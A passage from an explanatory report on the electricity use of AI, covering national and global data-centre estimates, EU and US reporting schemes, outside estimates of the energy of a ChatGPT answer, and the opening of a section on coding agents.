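The report grew out of ITU hackathons, and its examples are mostly prototypes. One prototype, SumEarth, is meant to combine live data from data centres with a user's prompts and show the emissions of each prompt. That would need the cooperation of the companies that run the models, and ITU names no commercial AI service that supplies such data. Another prototype estimates training energy from the GPU's rated power and PUE, although ITU criticises overreliance on indirect estimates. The proposals also lack a rule for dividing a batch's energy or idle capacity among prompts, so two providers could follow them and still publish figures that can't be compared.

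Microsoft's researchers cited confidentiality, but providers have otherwise said little about why they withhold figures for energy per request. Google says its customer reports have some gaps because it can't always match a product to the internal services behind it. It also combines price-list items into products to increase confidence in the numbers. In 2025 it removed two services from the reports because it might have assigned them the wrong emissions.

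Commercial secrecy seems to explain the absence of averages for whole models better than the difficulty of allocation does. Allocation is difficult, but providers already count tokens for billing, and Google has calculated such averages for the models behind Gemini. Energy per token would help competitors estimate a provider's costs and profit margins, and a monthly average would reveal almost as much as live readings for every prompt.

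## Estimates of national and global data-centre electricity

Cloud providers have the bills and power readings for their own data centres, but anyone who wants a national or global total usually has to estimate it. No source comprehensively measures data-centre electricity use in the United States, according to a statement by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, in Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The most widely used totals come from stock models, which multiply the number of servers in operation by the power each one probably draws.

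### From shipments to terawatt-hours

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produces the main estimate for the United States. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, published the latest version in June. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Add the year's shipments to the servers already running, and subtract those that have reached the end of an assumed lifetime.
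2. Estimate the average power of each type of server over the year.
3. Multiply the number of servers by their average power and by the 8,760 hours in a year, then add storage and network equipment.
4. Multiply by PUE to include cooling and power conversion.

Suppose a country installed 100,000 accelerators five years ago and 150,000, 200,000, 250,000 and 300,000 in the years since. If each lasts five years, a million are now running. Each can draw 1.2 kW, including its share of the host, and draws 70% of that on average. With a PUE of 1.2, the annual total is:

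1,000,000 × 1.2 kW × 0.70 × 1.2 × 8,760 hours = 8.8 billion kWh, or 8.8 TWh

| Change to the example | Electricity per year |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8 TWh |
| Average load of 50% instead of 70% | 6.3 TWh |
| Lifetime of four years instead of five | 7.9 TWh |
| PUE of 1.1 instead of 1.2 | 8.1 TWh |

Shortening the lifetime by a fifth lowers the total by only a tenth, because the oldest chips come from the year with the fewest shipments. Smith and colleagues find a similar effect for the United States, where reducing the lifetime of AI servers from five years to four lowers their estimate for 2030 by 9%.

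### How busy the servers are

The load in this example is a server's average power as a share of its maximum. Smith and colleagues derive it from utilisation, which is the average amount of computing a server does as a share of the most it could do. The two differ because an idle server still draws power:

Average power = working power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

The table applies this to a hypothetical server that has a rated power of 10 kW and draws 7.5 kW when working. The utilisation and idle values are those Smith and colleagues use for 2030.

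| Use of the server | Utilisation | Idle power | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 2 kW | 6.4 kW |
| Inference, central estimate | 20% | 2 kW | 3.1 kW |
| Inference, high-energy scenario | 30% | 3 kW | 4.35 kW |

There is little evidence for these inference values. The idle power of 20% of the rating comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle power could reach 50% in commercial AI data centres, because operators keep servers more active so that they respond quickly. At 50%, the hypothetical server would average 5.5 kW at the same utilisation. A hardware architect at a large chip manufacturer supported the 20% figure, but it is unclear whether it holds after customers change the settings.

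The utilisation of inference servers is even less certain. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) assumed 40%. The new report assumes 20% by 2030, after several experts said that companies buy enough servers for the busiest hours and leave much of that capacity unused at other times. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they have no verifiable data to confirm this.

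Google's measurement of Gemini suggests that machines are busier than the table implies. Idle machines used about 10% of that service's energy, whereas idle power makes up about half of the table's 3.1 kW. The comparison is rough because an active machine can be doing far less computing than it could. It also covers only one company, which probably keeps its machines busier than most. Even so, average server power figures from a few operators would improve the national estimate more than further interviews with experts.

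### Counting the chips

Server counts come from market research firms, mainly IDC and Omdia. IDC puts accelerator shipments at just over seven million in 2024 and expects 19 million in 2030. Analysts estimate these figures by combining reports from server makers with data on chip and memory production, and by converting sales revenue into numbers of chips using assumed average prices.

Smith and colleagues found that some recent forecasts of shipments in 2030 were as little as half those in earlier editions, even though expected revenue had gone up. Companies are buying fewer but larger and more expensive chips. Power rises with the area of silicon, so a count of chips that ignored their size would be a poor guide to electricity use. IDC therefore now forecasts high-end GPUs in units equivalent to one NVIDIA B300, a recent large model.

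Chips that companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPUs, are harder to track because their makers rarely publish numbers. IDC has only a worldwide count of these chips, and Smith and colleagues assign all of them to the United States. This must overstate the US count somewhat, since Google also rents out TPUs in the Netherlands and Taiwan. To test the effect of uncertainty, Smith and colleagues also run a scenario with 15% fewer accelerators of all kinds, which lowers the 2030 total by 11%.

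### The current totals

The International Energy Agency (IEA) uses a similar model for the whole world. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) bases its estimates on physical shipments of servers, with projections from Omdia. Both organisations therefore rely partly on the same market research, so agreement between their estimates is weaker confirmation than it would be if their sources were independent.

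| Estimate | Region and year | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, all data centres | World, 2025 | 485 TWh |
| IEA, all data centres | World, 2030 | about 950 TWh |
| IEA, AI-focused data centres | World, 2030 | about 465 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues, all data centres | United States, 2024 | 192 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues, all data centres | United States, 2030 | 649 TWh (range 521–843) |
| Smith and colleagues, AI servers without cooling | United States, 2030 | about 357 TWh |

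IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use grew by 17% in 2025 for all data centres and by 50% for AI-focused ones. Data centres used slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity that year. In the United States, they used 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024, and Smith and colleagues expect that share to be 11.8% in 2030.

The range of 521–843 TWh is a stress test. Its ends combine the lowest or the highest value of every assumption, which is unlikely to happen. The idle power and utilisation of inference servers, both poorly known, together have the largest effect. Raising both to the levels in the high-energy scenario increases the 2030 total from 649 to 782 TWh without adding any servers.

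The two models give similar estimates for past years but differ for 2030. *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the IEA's 2025 report, projects that US data centres will use 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 130%. That implies about 185 TWh in 2024, close to the Berkeley laboratory's 192 TWh, and about 425 TWh in 2030. The laboratory's 2030 estimate is about 50% higher.

Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about future shipments. Differences in how the forecasts treat bottlenecks may also contribute. Smith and colleagues do not model changes in supply chains or in the availability of grid power, while the IEA says its central case accounts for physical and financial limits on growth. In 2026, the IEA left its forecast of the world total for 2030 almost unchanged despite booming investment, partly because transformers take two to three years to arrive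 and grid connections can take five to ten. Smith and colleagues used newer shipment data than the IEA had in 2025, but both forecasts remain uncertain.

### What counts as AI

Smith and colleagues separate AI by type of server and the IEA by type of building, so neither model measures which computations are AI. Smith and colleagues count every server with accelerators as an AI server, plus some that have only ordinary processors but extra memory and network capacity for AI work. The IEA defines "AI-focused" data centres as those with large numbers of accelerated servers.

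Each definition includes some non-AI computing and misses some AI. Accelerators also run scientific simulations, and a company can run a small AI model on a conventional server. A count of AI servers leaves out the storage and other equipment in an AI-focused data centre. If an ordinary data centre has a few accelerators, Smith and colleagues' AI total includes them but the IEA's does not.

Estimates also differ in whether they include cooling. In Smith and colleagues' central estimate for 2030, AI servers use 357 TWh before cooling, or 55% of US data-centre electricity. At the PUE of 1.136 that they expect for AI facilities, the same servers account for about 405 TWh, or 62% of the total. The IEA's 465 TWh is for whole data centres and is 49% of its world total. The two forecasts together would leave only about 60 TWh for AI in the rest of the world, including China. They can't both be right,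 so the difference between them is not a meaningful estimate of AI electricity use outside the US.

Some official projections count only servers. The EIA expects servers in US commercial buildings to use 446–818 TWh in 2050. The Berkeley laboratory's projection of 649 TWh for 2030 also includes cooling, storage and networks, and its figure for servers alone is about 425 TWh. The EIA's low case is only slightly higher than that, and therefore implies hardly any growth in server electricity use between 2030 and 2050.

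The IEA says AI-focused consumption will more than triple by 2030, which implies a 2025 figure of at most about 155 TWh, or just under a third of the 485 TWh total.

### Estimates from chip supply

Alex de Vries-Gao, one of the critics of Google's emissions accounting, estimated AI's power demand in 2025 from the supply of chips. He started with the number of accelerators that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could package into finished modules, and multiplied it by the power of each system to get the most power the new machines could draw. He then converted that maximum into electricity use by assuming a load and a PUE.

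This approach is useful because few companies can make the most advanced chips, so the bottleneck limits everybody. It also includes chips that cloud companies design for their own use, provided that TSMC packages them. The IEA uses a related check based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large quantities. Analysts it cites estimate that factories can make enough for about 25 GW of AI servers a year until 2027, which is roughly the rate at which the IEA's central case adds servers.

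But supply sets only an upper limit. At the 70% load and PUE of 1.2 in the earlier example, 25 GW of servers would use 184 TWh a year. At a load of 31%, the value for the invented inference server, they would use 81 TWh. The method therefore depends on the same uncertain load as a stock model, although it gives an earlier warning of growth. Chips may also sit in storage until a data centre has power for them, and a factory count doesn't show which country they end up in.

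### Estimates from individual sites

Other researchers start with individual data centres. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company announcements to estimate the power capacity of the largest AI data centres. The IEA cites Epoch AI's data for the Middle East, where planned gigawatt-scale sites have about ten times the capacity of all the region's existing data centres. Site data show where electricity demand will arise, which a count of chips can't do. They are much less complete for small data centres and for companies that rent space in another company's data centre.

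Guidi and colleagues, a Harvard-led team, estimated the electricity use and emissions of 403 very large US data centres site by site. They put electricity use at roughly 82 TWh a year, as reported in Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). That would be about 43% of the Berkeley laboratory's total for 2024, though the periods differ slightly. Smaller sites, including company server rooms, and any large sites missing from the list would account for the rest. In Oregon, data centres' share of electricity use rose from about 3% to 23% in a decade, which shows that a national average is a poor guide to a single grid.

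### Capacity is not consumption

A data centre's capacity is the most power it could draw. A 100 MW site would use 876 GWh a year at full power, but 438 GWh at an average of 50 MW. Guidi and colleagues say the sites they studied have average capacities of 40 MW or more. At 40 MW each, 403 sites could use 141 TWh a year, so 82 TWh corresponds to at most 58% of capacity.

"Capacity" can also mean the computing equipment a building is designed to hold, or the connection its owner has requested from the grid operator. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use about half of their grid connections on average, because they need spare capacity for failures and maintenance. Their figure of 649 TWh for 2030 is an average draw of 74 GW, which would require 148 GW of grid connections. The IEA adds that operators often request an oversized connection and then fill the building with servers gradually.

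Requests to connect to the grid are an even weaker guide, because many of the proposed projects will not be built. In Texas, the queue of large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA. The highest demand ever recorded on the state's grid is 85 GW. If every project in the queue ran at full power all year, they would use about 2,000 TWh, more than four times as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

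Even capacity that has been built can grow faster than electricity use. The IEA tracks the most advanced AI sites by satellite and found that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months, while electricity consumption by all AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. The growth rates differ partly because the second group is larger and older, and partly because new buildings take time to fill.

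### Reporting in the European Union

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres to report their energy use if their installed computing equipment has a power demand above 500 kW, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide by the European data-centre industry association (EUDCA). Operators had to submit data for 2023 by September 2024, and since 2025 the deadline for the previous year's data has been 15 May. They report on energy and sustainability, computing equipment and data traffic. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details.

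EUDCA explains that operators have to report computing equipment only if they installed it after 6 June 2024. If servers last about five years, the equipment data will remain incomplete until about 2029, so it can't yet replace the shipment counts in a stock model. None of the three headings separates AI from other computing.

The public sees much less of this data than the authorities do. Under the directive, operators should publish their data, except for trade secrets. The Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for a fossil-free internet, notes that data-centre companies say their energy data is a trade secret. They must still submit it to the European Commission through their national authorities. The Commission publishes combined figures on an online dashboard, and in July 2025 released an analysis of the first round of data.

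The first results concern efficiency more than total consumption. Renewable sources supplied 87% of the reporting sites' energy, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. This share probably largely reflects purchasing contracts; if so, it has the same limits as market-based emissions. Water use varied widely around an industry threshold of 0.4 litres per kWh, and PUE varied with the climate, the season and the age of the building.

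These averages describe only the sites that reported. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) finds that there were serious doubts about the first dataset's reliability and that disputes over confidentiality compromised the second. An incomplete sample can still give a useful estimate of PUE, but adding up the reported electricity would understate the EU total by an unknown amount.

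The European Commission still intends to build on the scheme. It is preparing a rating for data centres and has announced work on minimum performance standards. Its draft regulation sets out the labelling rules (European Commission, 2026).

### Surveys in the United States

The United States is at an earlier stage. In March, the EIA (2026) began three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC. It asked 196 companies in these areas to each report on at least one data centre. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, the site, servers and cooling.

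In April, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published the EIA's plan to develop a mandatory national survey, which Warren and Senator Josh Hawley had requested. The EIA told the senators that it would first run pilots in at least three more states, and that it was also asking about electricity that data centres generate on site. Utility sales records would miss this electricity.

On 27 November 2026, the agency proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872. It would cover every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment and have about 1,400 respondents. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that the definition includes power and cooling systems and extends to campuses whose buildings share them. The survey totals should therefore have much the same boundary as the Berkeley laboratory's, and could finally be used to test its model.

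The EIA wants to start the survey in 2027, with data for 2026. Comments are open until 26 January 2027, and the form still needs federal approval. Voltgrid News points out that the proposal doesn't list the questions or specify whether companies must answer them. If answering is voluntary, the survey could be much less useful, because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to reply. The EIA would publish only combined figures, as the EU does.

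In *Information is Power* (2026), the US advocacy group ARI asks Congress to mandate reports that break down consumption within each facility. ARI argues that without reliable data, grid operators have to plan too cautiously, which raises costs for consumers.

Grid operators have begun to collect data for their own purposes. PJM, whose network covers 13 states, proposed a registry of large electricity users in July. Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, reports that PJM could cut these users' power during shortages. 商傳媒 reports second-hand that federal regulators have since approved a registry for users above 50 MW. Such a registry would show who can draw a lot of power, but calculating annual electricity use also requires meter readings.

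### Training, inference and individual companies

Smith and colleagues do not independently estimate how these totals divide between training and inference. They assume that training takes about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and roughly 20% in 2030, based on information from Omdia and supported by industry opinion, and use this ratio only to set the servers' average utilisation. Applying the 2030 share to 357 TWh gives 71 TWh for training, but that figure follows directly from the assumed share.

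Meters alone can't show the split between training and inference, because the same accelerators can train a model at night and answer requests during the day. Some work is also hard to classify. When the Allen Institute trained its Olmo reasoning model, most of the energy for that stage went to generating answers, which uses the hardware in the same way as inference. A national survey would need a rule for such cases before anyone could compare the replies.

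Dividing a total among companies is just as difficult. The IEA adds up the published electricity use of Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta, and gets 110 TWh for 2024, about 27% of its world total. This sum is partly an estimate, because the IEA had to derive Amazon's share from its water use. Like Google's company total, the sum covers much more than AI, and it includes the electricity AI developers use on servers rented from these companies.

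For the same reason, dividing a national total by a guess at the number of chatbot answers doesn't give the energy used for one answer. That would require job records like those Google used to measure Gemini, and the EU's reporting headings and the topics of the EIA's pilots don't include them.

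## Estimates of ChatGPT's energy from outside OpenAI

OpenAI has not published the power readings and job records that would show how much energy a ChatGPT answer uses. Outsiders have been estimating it since 2023, and their best-known figure has fallen from about 3 Wh to about 0.3 Wh. The largest part of that fall came from assuming shorter answers.

### From 3 Wh to 0.3 Wh

The 3 Wh estimate comes from a 2023 article by Alex de Vries-Gao, then publishing as Alex de Vries. De Vries-Gao took an estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs by the research firm SemiAnalysis and converted it into energy, using the maximum power of an A100 server, about 800 W per GPU. The result before rounding was 2.9 Wh per answer, equivalent to 13 seconds of one GPU's time.

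In February 2025, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* repeated the exercise for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model. The calculation has four steps:

1. Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations for each active parameter. Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters, so one token takes 200 billion operations.
2. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 100 trillion operations.
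3. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI assumed that it achieves 10% of this in practice, so the answer needs about one second of GPU time.
4. An H100 and its share of the server and building can draw 1,500 W. At an assumed 70% of that, one second takes 1,050 J, or 0.29 Wh.

The table separates the changes that produced the tenfold fall.

| Assumption | 2023 estimate | 2025 estimate | Effect on energy |
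|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 2,000 | 500 | ÷ 4 |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 100 billion | ÷ 1.75 |
| Power per GPU, with its share of other equipment | 800 W | 1,050 W | × 1.3 |
| Everything else | | | ÷ 1.9 |
| Energy per answer | 2.9 Wh | 0.29 Wh | ÷ 10 |

"Everything else" is the factor left over after the first three. It includes the H100's higher speed, different assumptions about how well the chips are used, and the 4,000 input tokens that the 2023 calculation includes and the 2025 one treats as negligible.

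Only part of the fall in the estimates reflects better technology. The 2023 method assumed an answer of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, but Epoch AI cites a large set of chatbot conversations in which answers averaged fewer than 270 tokens. With 500 tokens, the 2023 method would have given about 0.7 Wh. Energy per output token fell from 5.2 to 2.1 J, a factor of 2.5.

Epoch AI's least certain inputs are the model's size and the 10% utilisation. Epoch AI supports the utilisation figure with market prices. Companies that host the open model Llama 3.1 405B charged about $3.50 per million output tokens, while renting an H100 cost about $2 an hour. At those prices, a million tokens took 1.75 GPU-hours if the hosts broke even, and less if they made a profit. Based on the break-even figure, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need about a quarter as much GPU time, or 0.8 seconds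 for 500 tokens, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of one second.

Epoch AI says other assumptions could lower the estimate to 0.1 Wh or raise it to 4 Wh. Long inputs also raise it, to about 2.5 Wh for a prompt of 10,000 tokens and almost 40 Wh for one of 100,000.

The group has since published a higher figure of 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's response to a 100-word message (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). The new figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so it doesn't show that answers now take twice as much energy.

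### Altman's 0.34 Wh

On 10 June 2025, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours". The passage, which Willison (2025) reproduces, also gives a figure of 0.000085 gallons (0.32 mL) of water per query but describes no method. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomes a number to compare with other estimates but notes that a lot is missing.

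Altman did not say whether OpenAI had measured the energy or estimated it, which models and equipment the figure covers, or whether "average" means the mean. His water figure works out at 0.95 litres per kWh, close to the 1.15 litres that Google's data centres consume for cooling. It probably leaves out the water that power plants consume, which some estimates put at several litres per kWh.

As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have explained or updated the energy figure. In September, Altman said that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond. Darth Sahara (2026), in *38 000 запросов ChatGPT равны одному миндалю?*, says nobody can independently confirm this. At 0.32 mL each, 38,000 queries would use about 12 litres, a common estimate for growing an almond, so the comparison may just restate the 2025 water figure.

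### Estimating energy from speed

Anyone can time a closed model's answers. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, took the speeds of 30 models from the testing company Artificial Analysis and combined them with assumptions about the hardware:

Energy per answer = time taken × (share of GPU power + share of other server power) × PUE

The time a request takes is the wait for the first token plus the time to produce the rest. For GPT-4o, Jegham and colleagues assumed a server with eight H100s or similar GPUs, rated at 10.2 kW, that handles eight requests at once. In their model, the GPUs draw about half of their combined 5.6 kW rating, and the other parts draw half of the remaining 4.6 kW. Each request's share is an eighth of the total, or about 650 W, which a PUE of 1.12 raises to 730 W. An answer that takes two seconds would then use 0.41 Wh.

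Their own result for a 300-token GPT-4o answer is 0.42 Wh, with a standard deviation of 0.13 Wh. That spread does not include uncertainty about the batch size, which affects the result more. In their sensitivity analysis, a batch of four gives about 0.76 Wh and a batch of 16 about 0.24 Wh.

Jegham and colleagues chose a batch size of eight because most hosted models start answering within a second, and earlier studies associate that speed with batches of 4 to 16. But the ML.ENERGY researchers ran open models in batches of hundreds. A busy commercial service may also use batches that large, which would make Jegham and colleagues' energy estimate too high.

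A more basic problem with inferring energy from speed is that the formula assigns more energy to slower answers, but an operator can slow answers down by putting more requests in each batch, which reduces the energy per answer. This could have distorted Jegham and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4o mini, whose short answers they put at 0.42 Wh, the same as those of the larger GPT-4o. They concluded that OpenAI was running the mini model on older A100s because OpenAI served it more slowly than Microsoft did. Epoch AI mentions another possibility, that companies can serve a model more cheaply by generating tokens more slowly.

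### Modelling a fully loaded server

*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, the Microsoft study by Oviedo and colleagues, starts from the number of tokens a busy server produces for all its users together:

Energy per answer = server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second × PUE

Suppose an H100 server draws 7.14 kW, which is 70% of its rating, and produces 2,300 tokens a second. A 300-token answer then accounts for 0.13 seconds of the server's output and uses about 930 J. A PUE of 1.2 raises the total to 0.31 Wh.

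The researchers repeated this calculation 10,000 times for each model, with randomly drawn answer lengths, power levels and PUEs. They took the token rates from NVIDIA's benchmarks of open models. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. For long reasoning answers, with a median of 5,000 output tokens, the median was 3.91 Wh, and the middle half ranged from 2.15 to 7.05 Wh.

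These ranges reflect differences between answers, servers and the three models, but not the possibility that a closed model is unlike all three. The benchmarks also describe fully loaded servers, so the estimate for a single answer leaves out the extra energy used per answer when servers are less busy.

Both methods also produce estimates for open models, which researchers can check against measurements. Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas (2025) made more than 32,500 measurements of open models, including two models that appear in both studies.

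| Wh per answer of about 300 tokens | Jegham and colleagues | Oviedo and colleagues | Measured by Caravaca and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.99 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The speed-based estimates are 14 and 6 times the measured values. Cooling and the rest of the server could explain a factor of about two. Jegham and colleagues also give 0.25 Wh for Llama 3.3 70B, less than a quarter of their figure for Llama 3.1 70B. The speed of a particular hosted service therefore seems to affect their results heavily.

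The Microsoft estimates are much closer to the measurements, though not as close as they appear in the table, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and the measurements used 16-bit. Oviedo and colleagues adjust the measurements for this difference and get 0.05 and 0.21 Wh. Their own estimates are almost twice as high, which is roughly the expected gap if the measurements cover only GPUs, as most published ones do.

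### Matching closed models to measured ones

A third approach is to measure the energy use of many open models and use the results to predict that of a closed one. EcoLogits, an open-source tool, does this for individual calls to commercial AI services. It applies the relationship between an open model's size and its energy per token to an assumed size for the closed model, so a wrong guess about size leads to a wrong energy estimate. None of the 134 estimates in Bahi's database comes from EcoLogits.

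In September 2026, the research and advisory company Sustainable AI Group launched CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range). The company tested more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 runs with different hardware and batch sizes. According to its *CLEER Dashboard*, the method matches each closed model to the open models whose observed performance is most similar, then estimates the closed model's energy use from their measured power curves.

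The main published results are ratios between models:

- For the same task, the choice of model can change energy use more than 30-fold.
- Top-tier models such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol use nearly four times as much energy, on average, as lighter ones such as Haiku and Terra.
- In about one in five comparisons between two models, the cheaper one had the higher estimated energy.

Given the last result, methods that infer a closed model's size from its price, such as Llopis-Garcia's, may be unreliable. The ratios also hold only if every model processes the same number of tokens, so they understate the energy used by a model that writes longer answers.

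CLEER improves on purely theoretical estimates by using power curves from real measurements. But matching by performance can fail to distinguish a large model from a small one run in large batches. The dashboard's default PUE is 1.45, a US average. Using it instead of the 1.12 that Jegham and colleagues use for Microsoft would alone raise an estimate by 29%.

Gemini needs a separate method because Google runs it on its own TPUs, which outsiders can't measure directly. Sustainable AI Group starts from Google's published accelerator energy and adjusts it for the speed of each Gemini model. It calibrates its other estimates against the few figures that providers have disclosed, so CLEER can't independently confirm those figures. Boris Gamazaychikov, who heads Sustainable AI Group, says in Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) that he hopes providers who think the estimates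 are wrong will respond with data.

### One Google figure scaled to 41 models

The ImpactLLM Observatory, a website that estimates the energy of 41 models, relies even more on Google's disclosure. *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts* gives its central formula:

Energy per request = 0.24 Wh × (S ÷ 180)^0.95 × (T ÷ 1,990)^0.92

S is the model's active parameters in billions, adjusted for features such as its context window. T is the number of input tokens plus 1.8 times the number of output tokens. For a model with S = 90 and a request with 500 input and 300 output tokens, T is 1,040 and the result is about 0.07 Wh.

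The 0.24 Wh is Google's median for a Gemini prompt. The other numbers are assumptions. Google has not published the figure of 180 billion parameters or the token counts (1,000 input and 550 output) that give the weighted total of 1,990. Pachot and Petit, who designed the method, describe the exponents and the output-token weight of 1.8 as their own starting assumptions.

For a standard request, the website's estimates range from 0.0056 Wh for Ministral 3B to 2.99 Wh for Claude Opus 4.1. Its estimates of 2.79 Wh for GPT-5.2 and 0.0155 Wh for GPT-4o mini imply adjusted sizes of about 2,400 billion and 10 billion active parameters, respectively. OpenAI has not published either model's size, so the difference in estimated energy mostly reflects a guess about the difference in size.

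The 41 results cannot serve as an independent check on Google's figure, because all of them would be half as high if Google had reported 0.12 Wh. They also don't agree well with estimates from other methods. Jegham and colleagues estimate 0.42 Wh for GPT-4o mini, which is 27 times ImpactLLM's estimate, even though they assume a shorter request.

Pachot and Petit present the method as a quick way to compare models while keeping every assumption visible, and argue that it is better than making unsupported claims. The method is useful for showing how a result depends on its inputs, but any ranking of closed models it produces is only as accurate as the sizes assumed for them.

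### How much the agreement proves

To convert the published estimates to a common boundary, Bahi multiplies three accelerator-only figures by Google's ratio of 1.72, adds 13% for facility overhead to 19 others and leaves 110 unchanged. The conversion can't correct for how busy the machines were. When he applies it to Google's narrow figure of 0.10 Wh, he gets 0.17 Wh, well below the 0.24 Wh that Google measured across its fleet.

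His 33 estimates for a short answer range from 0.032 Wh, for an open model with eight billion parameters, to 3.3 Wh, which is the 2023 estimate plus facility overhead. The table lists the five estimates for default or typical commercial services, which lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh.

| Estimate | Wh per answer | Output tokens | Joules per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, measured | 0.24 | Not published | |
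| Epoch AI | 0.3 | 500 | 2.1 |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 | 300 (median) | 3.7 |
| Altman, no method given | 0.34 | Not published | |
| Jegham and colleagues | 0.42 | 300 | 5.0 |

The estimates agree partly because their different assumptions cancel out. Per output token, the three outside estimates differ by a factor of 2.4. If Epoch AI had also assumed 300 tokens, its estimate would have been about 0.18 Wh.

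The figures are also different kinds of average. Google's is a kind of median, and Altman's may be a mean. Oviedo and colleagues give a median of 0.31 Wh, but they calculate that a billion such queries would use 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh each. Removing their allowance for uneven demand, spare machines and networks leaves a mean of 0.56 Wh. If Altman's figure is a mean for active servers, it should be compared with 0.56 Wh.

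All three outside estimates assume H100-class servers, and two base their 70% power level partly on the same experiments by Microsoft researchers. If OpenAI's servers typically drew much less than their rated power, all three estimates would be too high.

Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh is especially weak support because nobody knows where it came from. It also has more influence than it deserves, because Bahi's reference value for a short answer is the median of seven estimates (these five and two for other models), and that median is Altman's figure.

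The best evidence for Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh is that Epoch published it four months before Altman's statement and six months before Google's measurement, so it could not have adjusted its assumptions to match either. Together with Google's data, this makes it likely that a typical short ChatGPT answer in 2025 used a few tenths of a watt-hour rather than 3 Wh. The evidence is too weak to distinguish 0.2 from 0.6 Wh, and it doesn't apply to reasoning models or to models OpenAI has released since.

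### From one answer to all data centres

At 0.34 Wh each, a billion answers a day use 340 MWh, an average draw of 14 MW. Bahi compares this with a forecast by the research firm Gartner that all data centres will use 565 TWh in 2026, an average of 64.5 GW, or about 4,500 times as much. The table adds some figures between the two.

| What the figure includes | Average power |
|---|---|
| A billion answers a day at 0.34 Wh | 14 MW |
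| A billion answers at the Microsoft study's mean, with spare machines and networks | 30 MW |
| The same, with 10% long reasoning answers | 71 MW |
| 2.5 billion answers a day with that mix | 177 MW |
| AI servers worldwide in 2026, at Gartner's share of 31% | 20 GW |
| All data centres worldwide in 2026 | 64.5 GW |

The figure of 2.5 billion is ChatGPT's reported daily volume in July 2025, and it has probably grown since. Ostrovsky puts the service at roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. More than two thirds of the 64.5 GW is for equipment other than AI servers, such as ordinary servers, storage and cooling.

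That still leaves a factor of more than 100 between the ChatGPT estimate and AI servers as a whole. Several things could fill it:

- long documents, images, video and coding agents, which take far more energy per task than a short answer;
- other companies' chatbots, AI features in search engines and office software, and models that businesses use through an API;
- training and experiments;
- spare capacity beyond what the Microsoft study allows for.

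No public data show how large each of these is. Dividing the 20 GW among ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily answers would give a meaningless 192 Wh each, more than 500 times Altman's figure.

The totals can't be used to check the per-answer figures either. In the Berkeley laboratory's forecast for the United States in 2030, changing only the assumed idle power and utilisation of inference servers adds 133 TWh, or an average of 15 GW. That is more than 80 times the 177 MW estimated here for ChatGPT, so even a tenfold error in the energy of a chat answer would fall well within the uncertainty of the total.

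## The energy of a coding agent's task

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer, so it can read a project's files, change them and test the result. The agent may call the model dozens of times to carry out one instruction. An estimate of 0.3 Wh for a chat answer is therefore a poor guide to the energy an agent's task uses. The best-known estimates for agents come from two users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, who based them on their own usage logs. One estimated that a typical session used 41 Wh, and the other about 600 Wh.

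### From one instruction to many model calls

A single message to a coding agent can set off five or ten long requests. Couch (2026) gives an example in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*. Couch typed "Familiarize yourself, please!", and the message went to Anthropic with about 20,000 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions. The model returned commands for listing the project's files. Software on Couch's laptop ran them and sent back the results with the whole conversation so far, and the model returned more commands.

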